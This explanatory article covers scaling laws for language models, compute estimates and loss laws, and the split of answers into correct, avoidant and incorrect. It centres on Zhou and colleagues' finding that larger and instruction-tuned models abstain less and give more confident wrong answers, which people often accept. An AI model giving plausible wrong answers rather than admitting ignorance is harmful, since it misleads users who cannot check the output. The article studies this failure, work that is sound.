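# Scaling laws for correct, avoidant and incorrect answers in language models

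## Correct, avoidant and incorrect answers, and what a scaling law says about them

A scaling law is a fitted relation between how well an AI model performs and its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, such relations have held over very wide ranges, and developers use them to plan a model before paying for it. The laws mostly describe how well models predict text or how often they answer questions correctly. When a model does not answer correctly, it may give a wrong answer or no answer, and researchers disagree about which becomes more common as models grow.

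### Training and what it costs

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the network gives more probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, another question, or a paragraph about something else, because the text it learned from contains all of these.

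Few people use a base model directly. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, on human judgements of its outputs, or on both, to produce an instruction-tuned model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the training of the base model pre-training and the further training post-training, and notes that developers often hope to reduce false statements during post-training.

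Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explain where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its compute was about 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. (Brown and colleagues start from 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³.) The estimate leaves out the attention operation, by which the network relates tokens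 to one another. For the models in their comparison, this typically came to less than a tenth of the total.

The formula is still in common use. *UberWeb* (2026) uses it to estimate that training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than five times the compute used to train GPT-3, although Qwen3-8B is less than a twentieth of its size. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token, N is the number of active parameters.

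Tuning a model after pretraining takes additional compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts tuning on examples at the same six operations per parameter and token. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training strengthens the ones that earn reward, takes more compute per token because the model must generate the responses and a reference copy must evaluate them. Tuning can still add very little to the total. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, list 5.77 × 10²³ operations for the largest BLOOM base model and 5.91 × 10²³ for its instruction-tuned version, a difference of about 2%. A plot against compute therefore has to distinguish base models from tuned ones, since the two can use almost the same compute and respond to questions very differently.

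### The power law of loss

Pre-training reduces the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

Hestness and colleagues had reported in 2017 that the loss of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this into a systematic account of language models. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss follows a power law in each ingredient so long as the others are not in short supply. For parameters the law is

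L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

with N₀ a fitted constant. The exponent for data is 0.095, and for compute, when a developer divides it optimally, 0.050. On logarithmic axes each law is a straight line. The slopes are shallow: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), accordingly presents the laws as a case of diminishing returns.

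Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, with little more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. The earlier experiments had used one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and most of the models had been small. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss with

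L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

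The form of the equation has held up better than the first published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Correcting the constants lowers the best ratio of training tokens to parameters from about 70 to about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, α = 0.35, β = 0.37), the formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so small differences in loss can evidently accompany large differences in test scores. The ratio of 20 is best for training alone, but a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards, which is a reason to train with a much higher ratio. Qwen3-8B, trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case.

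None of these equations has a term for answers. Loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, and only a small part of that text is replies to questions. A model with a lower loss imitates its training text more closely, including where a question gets a wrong reply or none. Later laws also predict accuracy from compute, but they don't distinguish incorrect answers from avoidant ones.

### One question, three outcomes

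SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, includes this one: which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup? The answer is Wout Weghorst. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use it to illustrate their grades:

- "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" is correct.
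- "I don't know the answer to that question" is not attempted, or, in the wording of Zhou and colleagues, avoidant.
- "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect.

Over a set of questions, let c be the share of correct outputs, a the share of avoidant ones and i the share of incorrect ones, so that c + a + i = 1. An output is avoidant if it gives no answer, whether deliberately or not. Abstention is deliberate avoidance, in which a model states that it does not know or will not answer. A base model that follows the question about Weghorst with a second football question has also avoided answering, though nothing in the output suggests a choice. Zhou and colleagues call such outputs non-conforming and count them in a.

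Comparisons of a and i are safest within a single benchmark, because grading rules and prompts differ somewhat between benchmarks. SimpleQA grades an answer as incorrect if it names Weghorst and then adds that van Dijk may also have scored. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, is more lenient towards hedging. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment and then offers two candidates, its answer is graded "not attempted". The benchmark also has a fourth grade for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. Wei and colleagues treat an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing as not attempted, whereas the judge's instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which reuses SimpleQA, list "incomplete" among the marks of an incorrect answer. Jackson and colleagues also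 tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which presumably leads to more abstention than a bare question would.

### What a two-way score leaves out

Most benchmarks report only the share of correct answers, c, and do not split the remaining 1 − c into avoidant and incorrect answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, they typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

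SimpleQA shows how much information is lost when avoidant and incorrect answers are grouped together. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly, its o1-mini 8.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%. All three have similarly low accuracy, but out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o-mini gave 905 wrong answers, o1-mini 634 and Claude 3 Haiku 196. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest accuracy of the three, yet it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers as GPT-4o-mini.

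### The identity that links accuracy to errors

To separate the two parts of the remainder, take only the outputs that are not correct and ask what share of them are wrong answers. This is the conditional error rate,

u = i / (a + i).

Zhou and colleagues call it ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Because the three shares sum to 1, a + i equals 1 − c. Putting this into the definition of u and rearranging gives

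i = (1 − c) × u.

This is true by definition, for any model and any set of questions. It splits the error rate into two factors: how often the model fails to be correct (1 − c), and how often such a failure is a wrong answer (u). Greater accuracy lowers the first factor but does not determine the second. Errors fall only if u grows by a smaller factor than 1 − c shrinks by.

For example, suppose a small model has c = 0.20 and u = 0.5, so i = 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. Suppose also that a larger model reaches c = 0.40.

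| Illustrative case | c | u | i = (1 − c) × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Larger model, u unchanged | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Larger model, break-even | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Larger model, u much higher | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

In the last row, accuracy doubles, but errors still rise by more than a third. The break-even value is the old error rate divided by the new remainder, 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

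Errors cannot keep growing alongside accuracy indefinitely, because u cannot exceed 1 and so errors cannot exceed 1 − c. The small model in the example starts with 40% errors, so any successor that gets more than 60% of the same questions right must make fewer errors, however often it guesses. A model with u near 1 avoids almost no questions, so each further point of accuracy removes about a point of error. Errors and accuracy can therefore rise together only if the questions are hard enough that the model still fails to answer many of them correctly, and only if it starts out avoiding a good share of them.

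Two pairs of models from Wei and colleagues' results fall on opposite sides of the break-even line. The shares are from their results, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

| Model on SimpleQA | c | a | i | u = i/(a+i) | c/(c+i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.051 | 0.753 | 0.196 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.369 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.905 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
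| GPT-4o | 0.382 | 0.010 | 0.608 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Opus and GPT-4o are larger than their siblings Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and far more accurate. GPT-4o-mini avoided almost no questions, so GPT-4o's extra correct answers replaced errors. Haiku avoided three quarters of the questions. Opus would have needed a u of at most 0.26 to make no more errors than Haiku, but its u was 0.48 and it made nearly twice as many. These models are tuned commercial products whose makers have not disclosed their sizes or training, and SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one OpenAI model had got wrong. The two pairs show that errors can either fall or rise in a larger model, but they cannot establish a trend with compute.

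A rise in u can also occur without a model giving wrong answers to questions it used to avoid. Suppose there are 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard. A small model gets 20 of the easy ones right and avoids the other 30. It avoids 10 of the hard ones and gets 40 wrong, so c = 0.20 and u = 0.5, as before. A larger model correctly answers 20 of the easy questions that the small one avoided and treats every other question the same way. Now c = 0.40, with 20 questions avoided and the same 40 wrong, so u has risen to 0.67. This happens because u covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and as accuracy rises, those become a different and usually harder set.

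In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) make a similar but broader argument against fitting curves to benchmark averages. In their synthetic example, ten systems of increasing size are tested on 1,000 questions in two groups, and scores in one group approach their ceiling sooner. A curve fitted to the averages of the seven smallest systems gives wrong predictions for the three largest, while a predictor that works question by question gives accurate ones. Likewise, the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect answers at two scales show only the net change. Finding out whether avoided questions became errors requires following the same questions from one model to the next.

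### Three measures, and one name for two of them

The error rate i is the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly, while the conditional error rate u describes how the model behaves when it does not have the right answer. Attempted accuracy, c/(c + i), which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", measures how far a user can trust an answer once the model has given one. Models with similar attempted accuracy can have very different error rates. Attempted accuracy is about 0.39 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, but GPT-4o gives about 65% more wrong answers because it attempts nearly every question.

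The term "hallucination rate" means different things in different papers. Kalai and colleagues use it for a plain error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. Jackson and colleagues use it for what is in effect u, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. They report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. By the identity, the model gave false answers to about 49% of all questions (0.61 × 0.81), not 81%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, the share was about 22%.

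### Three views of what scale does

Researchers disagree about how u changes as c rises. Zhou and colleagues argue that scaling and tuning turn avoidance into error, so u rises fast enough to offset the reduction in errors expected from greater accuracy. A rival view is that scale itself reduces errors, because larger models hold more knowledge, which shrinks 1 − c, and are better at recognising the limits of that knowledge, which limits u. Kalai and colleagues argue instead that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and that these incentives determine the error rate at any scale.

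## The view that scale turns avoidance into error

The claim that larger models give wrong answers where smaller ones avoid answering rests mainly on a September 2024 article in *Nature*. Zhou and colleagues put the same questions to 32 language models and plotted the shares of avoidant and incorrect answers against training compute, which earlier scaling studies had not done. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and the most capable was GPT-4, so the results don't describe current models. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, said in *Study* (2024), a SiliconANGLE news report, that the models now answer almost everything, "and that means more correct, but also more incorrect answers."

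The article's title says that larger models become "less reliable", where a reliable model is one whose errors follow a pattern that people can understand and plan around. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people reason to trust them with 3913 + 92, but they sometimes got that wrong. When a model declines a sum, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

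### The models and the questions

Ten of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT series, ten to Meta's LLaMA series and twelve to the BLOOM series from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Zhou and colleagues use "scaling up" for increases in parameters, data and compute. "Shaping up" covers what developers do to a model afterwards, such as tuning it on instructions, training it on human feedback or filtering its outputs. The base models are the four original GPT-3 models, the LLaMA models without "chat" in their names, and the BLOOM models whose names don't end in "z".

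Every model answered questions from five benchmarks, most of which the authors built for the purpose.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the most populous city within a set distance of another | Inverse of city popularity |
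| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions | Human ratings |
| Transforms | 730 | Extract, reorder or reformat information | Length of input and output, and the edits that separate them |

The science set combines 1,000 basic questions from OpenBookQA with 544 graduate-level questions from GPQA. The transforms set has ten questions for each of 73 tasks, such as finding the domain in an email address or shortening the keynotes in a conference schedule. Locality and science mainly test knowledge of the world, while the other three sets mostly require a model to work with information in the prompt. An average over all five is therefore a broader measure than a factual benchmark such as SimpleQA.

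Zhou and colleagues put each question in 15 phrasings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They set the temperature to zero, so a model always picked its most probable next token and chance played little part in the result. They used no system prompt, the standing instruction that developers often place before a user's message, so no such instruction told a model when to decline. With 9,327 questions, each model had about 140,000 prompts to answer. They report about 4.2 million answers in total, although 32 complete runs would produce nearly 4.5 million.

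### Grading and difficulty

Zhou and colleagues had millions of answers, too many to grade by hand, so they wrote rules and search patterns to look for the right answer in each output, which could be a single word or bury the answer in unrelated text. They report that the rules graded very accurately. They also released the models' outputs and grades. According to the repository's description in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, these are in encrypted files to keep the questions out of later models' training text.

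The avoidant category includes "epistemic" avoidance (responses saying that the model does not know the answer), refusals on ethical grounds, and non-conforming outputs. Counting non-conforming outputs as avoidance is questionable, because a base model that produces off-topic text hasn't declined to answer.

To find out whether models avoided the harder questions, the authors needed a common scale of difficulty. They began with several candidate measures for each benchmark, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of carries. In a survey called S1, they asked people how hard they expected sample questions to be, and kept the measure that best matched the replies. For science, they combined two existing sets of human ratings. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve that converts each measure into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail.

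On this scale, the three-letter anagram "efe" scores 18, the seven-letter "ngiotuq" scores 50, and a sixteen-letter one scores 97. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35. Naming the largest city within 39 km of Akil scores 99.87. The authors warn against reading much into small differences, because the scores reflect what people expected and the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

### Prudence

Three outcomes can be reduced to two in more than one way. Setting c against a + i gives accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also set c + a against i, and call c + a prudence: the share of answers that are either right or withheld. Since the shares sum to 1,

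prudence = c + a = 1 − i = 1 − (1 − c) × u.

Prudence can fall while accuracy rises, and a very inaccurate model can score well on it. On SimpleQA, for instance, Claude 3 Haiku has a prudence of 0.80 and GPT-4o only 0.39, although GPT-4o answers more than seven times as many questions correctly. A model that avoided every question would have perfect prudence but be useless. Prudence should therefore be read alongside accuracy, and the paper reports the two together.

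They add two more indicators, each calculated for both accuracy and prudence. Prompting stability is the chance that an answer keeps its grade when the phrasing changes. For accuracy, it is the average of the chance that a correct answer stays correct and the chance that any other answer does not become correct. Difficulty concordance measures how sharply a model goes from success to failure as questions get harder. A model that answered every question correctly up to some difficulty and none beyond it would have perfect concordance, so its users would know at what difficulty to stop trusting it.

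The tuned models gave correct answers more often than the base models, and their results varied less when a prompt was reworded. But they were less likely to avoid questions they couldn't answer correctly, and their successes matched human judgments of difficulty less closely.

### The scaling analysis

Those comparisons mix scale with tuning, since GPT-4 differs from the smallest GPT-3 model in both. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues limited the next step to models with known training compute. This removed six tuned OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and both versions of GPT-4, and left 17 base models and nine tuned ones.

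| Family | Base | Tuned | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4 | 0 | 0.35 to 175 billion | 300 billion | 6.4 × 10²⁰ to 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA | 4 | 0 | 6.7 to 65 billion | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-2 | 3 | 3 | 7 to 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.1 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 6 | 6 | 0.56 to 176 billion | 350 to 368 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ to 5.9 × 10²³ |

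For each model, the authors averaged the results over the phrasings and then over the five benchmarks. They plotted these averages against compute on a logarithmic axis, tracking base and tuned models separately.

Each of the nine tuned models is paired with a base model that has the same pre-training data and configuration. Tuning adds almost no compute, so the two models in each pair sit almost directly above one another on the plot. The vertical gap between them shows the effect of tuning, and the slope along each group shows the effect of scale. The match is slightly imperfect because BLOOMz ran in a compressed form to fit on one machine.

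| Share | Base models, with more compute | Tuned models, with more compute | Tuned compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, c | rises | rises | higher |
| Avoidant, a | falls | falls | much lower |
| Incorrect, i | rises considerably | does not fall | much higher |
| Conditional error rate, u | rises | rises | higher |

The claim that models become more "ultracrepidarian" is based on the bottom row. For the tuned models, the rise in that row follows arithmetically from the rows above, because if c rises and i does not fall, wrong answers make up a growing share of the responses that are not correct. This can happen without any avoided question turning into a wrong answer. If a model correctly answers every question it stops avoiding, a shrinks while i stays the same, so u rises.

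The base models provide stronger evidence because their share of wrong answers increased outright, which a change in the mix of unanswered questions cannot cause. Some outputs that had been avoidant or correct must have become wrong. Correct answers also became more common, so avoidance must have fallen by the sum of the two increases.

The article presents these findings as trends. Its text and methods contain no equation or exponent for any of the curves, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' law for loss has both. Readers therefore can't use the findings to calculate how many wrong answers a model with ten times the compute would give.

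### What counts as scale in the comparison

Compute is an imperfect summary of these models. Zhou and colleagues note that it reflects both parameters and data if a model is "well dimensioned", but several of theirs were not. The largest GPT-3 and BLOOM models were trained on about two tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 was best. Within each of those two families, the amount of training text hardly changes with model size, so more compute means more parameters. This doesn't always hold between families. BLOOM-176b and LLaMA-65b have almost the same listed compute, but LLaMA-65b has little more than a third of the parameters and was trained on nearly four times as much text.

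Some of the listed values also differ from the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The values for the BLOOM base models are about 1.5 to 1.6 times the estimate, and the value for LLaMA-13b is a little under 60% of it. These differences would move a point by less than a quarter of an order of magnitude on an axis that spans three, so they are unlikely to change the direction of the trends.

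The line for the tuned models has a more serious weakness, because changes along it may come from the kind of tuning as well as from scale. The five with the least compute are all BLOOMz models, which BigScience tuned on a large mixture of tasks in many languages. Three of the four with the most compute are LLaMA-2 chat models, which Meta tuned on human feedback and trained for safety.

The most striking loss of avoidance occurred in models outside the scaling analysis. In the GPT series, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo, and almost vanished in GPT-4. Lexin Zhou, the lead author, was referring to such models when explaining the rise in errors to IBM's *Large(r) language models*: "they now rarely avoid answering questions beyond their competence." But the largest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003 both have 175 billion parameters,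 so any change between those two came from tuning, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute went into GPT-4. The series therefore cannot show how much of the change scale caused. In the LLaMA family, the shift from avoidance to error was weaker, though still clear between the first models and the last.

### The same shift in lists of facts

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024), a Tel Aviv University study that appeared two months before the *Nature* article, points in the same direction and controls scale better. It examined what models do when they run out of facts. In the main test, the researchers gave models the start of a numbered list and asked for 25 items where at most 15 true ones existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They graded each item as correct, a repetition of an earlier item, or a hallucination, meaning a new but false item. A repetition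 adds no answer, so it corresponds roughly to avoidance.

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of eight base models of different sizes, all trained on the same data with the same procedure. When asked for 25 items, the smaller models listed few facts and then repeated them. The larger ones listed more correct facts and repeated themselves less, but also made up more items. Because asking for a set number forces a model to continue, Ivgi and colleagues repeated the test without naming one. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

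Another test used prompts requesting lists about people who do not exist, such as manga by the fictitious artist Haru Tanemura. Invented items made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% from larger ones. No model declined. Because no correct answer is possible, c is zero and u equals i. Larger models therefore cannot have raised u by answering the easier questions correctly and leaving a harder set behind, so this test gives cleaner evidence on u than the averages in the *Nature* article.

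Besides parameter count, the amount of training text and instruction tuning also affected the answers. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so Ivgi and colleagues could vary the amount of text while keeping the model size fixed. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. With further training, it gave more correct items and more false ones. On average, instruction-tuned models also repeated themselves less and invented more than their base versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version often stopped early or changed the subject and so listed fewer items of every kind.

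These lists measure a narrower behaviour than the five benchmarks, and repeating text in a loop is no more a sign of caution than going off topic. In both experiments, larger models less often failed to give an answer and more often gave a wrong one, but the results do not show that smaller models were aware of their limits.

### Avoidance does not follow difficulty

If a model avoided the questions it would otherwise get wrong, it would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sorting each benchmark's questions into 30 equal groups, from easiest to hardest, and calculating the shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect answers in each group. For all models, correct answers became rarer as difficulty increased. The human measures of difficulty predicted this decline well, except for BLOOM's results on addition.

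Avoidance correlated only weakly with difficulty, for example in the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science. In some other cases it rose at first and then levelled off. Wrong answers nearly always grew at least as fast as avoidant ones, so the hardest questions produced the most errors. In the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Zhou contrasts this with how people tend to hold back on problems that exceed their abilities.

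This finding complicates the claim that scale turns avoidance into error. Falling avoidance would do little harm if a model stopped avoiding only the questions it could answer. But the small base models avoided easy and hard questions alike, and as avoidance fell, what remained was still not concentrated on the questions the models were most likely to get wrong.

The models were not reliable on easy questions either. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions in any benchmark, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect on the easier questions. In the same press release, the Universitat Politècnica de València recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that the mismatch between what people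 and models find hard might diminish over time, but it did not diminish in these three families.

According to the article, problems with easy questions persisted while performance on hard ones improved. Some accounts of the study go further. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya who commented on it for Spain's Science Media Centre, described larger models as becoming less reliable on simpler questions. A model that improves only on hard questions may disappoint its users more often even though it has become no worse at easy ones, because its successes lead them to expect more.

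### People often accept the wrong answers

The effect of a wrong answer depends on whether the reader notices it. In a second survey, S2, Zhou and colleagues showed people questions with the models' outputs and asked them to mark each output as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to say they were unsure. The most serious mistake is marking a wrong answer as correct.

People made this mistake often. It was rare only for easy sums in the addition benchmark and over a wider range of difficulty in the anagram benchmark. Answers in both are simple to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the letters of the proposed word with those in the puzzle, whereas checking whether a named city is the largest within 98 km of Altea takes a map and population figures. Participants could recognise a question as hard and still accept a wrong answer to it, and they did not reject more outputs as questions got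 harder.

News reports put the rate of misjudgement between 10% and 40%. SiliconANGLE gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for hard ones, while Futurism gives only the range. The article's results don't fit SiliconANGLE's split well, because people also missed many errors on easy questions in locality, science and transforms.

The participants came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and most were not experts in the subjects of the questions. Specialists would presumably catch more errors in their own fields. But many users ask about subjects they don't know well, and when a model gives them a plausible error instead of an avoidant answer, they lose the only visible sign that it has failed.

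### Why avoidance would turn into error

Zhou and colleagues do not think scale makes this trend inevitable. They write that scaling and tuning "currently" exchange avoidance for error, and suggest that the pattern may reflect developers' aims. Larger training collections tend to include more difficult examples and to give more weight to authoritative sources. These could dominate the loss at the expense of simple examples, which might explain why easy questions improved so little. During tuning, developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite an Anthropic project that aimed for a model that is "never evasive".

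They offer both explanations as possibilities, and their experiments test neither. The tuning explanation fits the gap between tuned models and their base versions, and it resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers reward guessing. But it cannot explain why errors rose among the base models, which had no such tuning. Larger training collections cannot fully explain that rise either, because Ivgi and colleagues observed a similar shift in Pythia models all trained on the same text.

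A simpler explanation is that larger base models more often respond to a question with an answer. Ivgi and colleagues found that larger Pythia models failed less often to follow the task's format. A model that follows the format gives an answer even when it lacks the fact, and some of those answers will be wrong. If this is right, part of the rise in errors is a side effect of learning to respond to questions at all.

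Zhou and colleagues believe the trend could be different, so they suggest collecting much larger sets of human judgements about which questions are hard and which answers are wrong, and using these in training to penalise errors that people would miss. They also suggest that models for medicine and other critical fields could have an option to reject a question, or that a second AI system could decide when those models should abstain. Futurism reports a simpler proposal from Hernández-Orallo, which is to set a threshold of difficulty above which the chatbot says that it does not know. Any such threshold would also suppress some correct answers, since GPT-4 and its contemporaries solved a fair number of questions that people expected to be very hard.

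### Limits of the study and later models

The paper lists three limitations. Most survey participants were not experts, which makes many difficulty scores high. The researchers did not know how often people use each of the 15 phrasings in practice, so the averages may give rare ones too much weight. The study covered three model families with particular histories and left out models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning.

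The weight given to each phrasing matters most for base models. The answers of the original GPT-3 models and all the LLaMA models depended heavily on wording, even in addition, and some of these models could answer easy questions only with certain phrasings. A base model is more likely to complete "3913 + 92 =" with a number than to respond to a polite request for the sum. Different phrasings could therefore have changed the measured level of avoidance, and perhaps its slope. Tuned models were less sensitive to phrasing, though their results still varied in some cases.

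After the experiments, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked informally at four newer models and collected dozens of examples in a shared document. The models were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The two OpenAI models were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1% of each benchmark, o1-mini and o1-preview often spent 50 to 140 seconds on a problem and then gave a wrong answer instead of responding that they could not solve it.

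The examples show that these failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how common they were, because the authors picked them as illustrations and give no totals. A model that abstained on nine out of ten hard questions could produce the same kind of example as one that never abstained. The group has since returned to the problem of predicting what a model will get right, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

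The idea that bigger models are less reliable reappears in a different form in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which measured how often claims lacked support in long answers from eleven models in the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer unsupported claims at the start of their answers, but the rate then grew by a larger proportion as the answer went on. On one benchmark, LongFact++, the smallest Qwen3 model started with 63% of its claims unsupported, and that rate had risen by a relative 14% by the end. The largest started at 11%, and its rate rose by a relative 153%.

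In absolute terms, the larger model was still far more accurate. The percentages imply that its rate of unsupported claims reached about 28% at the end of an answer, against about 72% for the small one. Errors did raise the chance of further errors by a larger factor in larger models. Among Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. But the chance itself fell with size in both cases, from 74% to 29% after a supported claim and from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti did not measure avoidance, and the results describe how errors spread within an answer. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims mostly rose with size.

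## The view that scale reduces errors by adding knowledge and self-knowledge

The opposing view rests on two premises: larger models hold more knowledge, which raises c, and they can better tell where it ends, which holds u down. (Separate laws, covered later, relate a model's size to the number of facts it memorises.)

If a model attempts every question, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o nearly did on SimpleQA, its error rate is 1 − c, so a law that predicts accuracy from compute also predicts errors. In that case, the premise about knowledge is enough on its own to show that scale reduces errors.

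### From compute to accuracy

Researchers often predict accuracy in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. When Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a single step in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicting accuracy directly from parameters and training tokens, they missed by more than 30 points on average. For their two-step forecast, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

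Their first step takes the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss on ordinary text and applies it to task loss, L. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Each benchmark gets its own constants. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

c(L) = g + h / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀))).

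Here g is roughly the accuracy of guessing, g + h is the maximum accuracy, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and s sets the steepness of the curve. A given fall in loss raises accuracy most near L₀ and barely changes it when accuracy is close to g or g + h.

The forecasts came within 2 points of the true accuracy on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where they were off by about 17% of the true accuracy. Forecasts tended to be worse on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated late in training (correlation 0.82).

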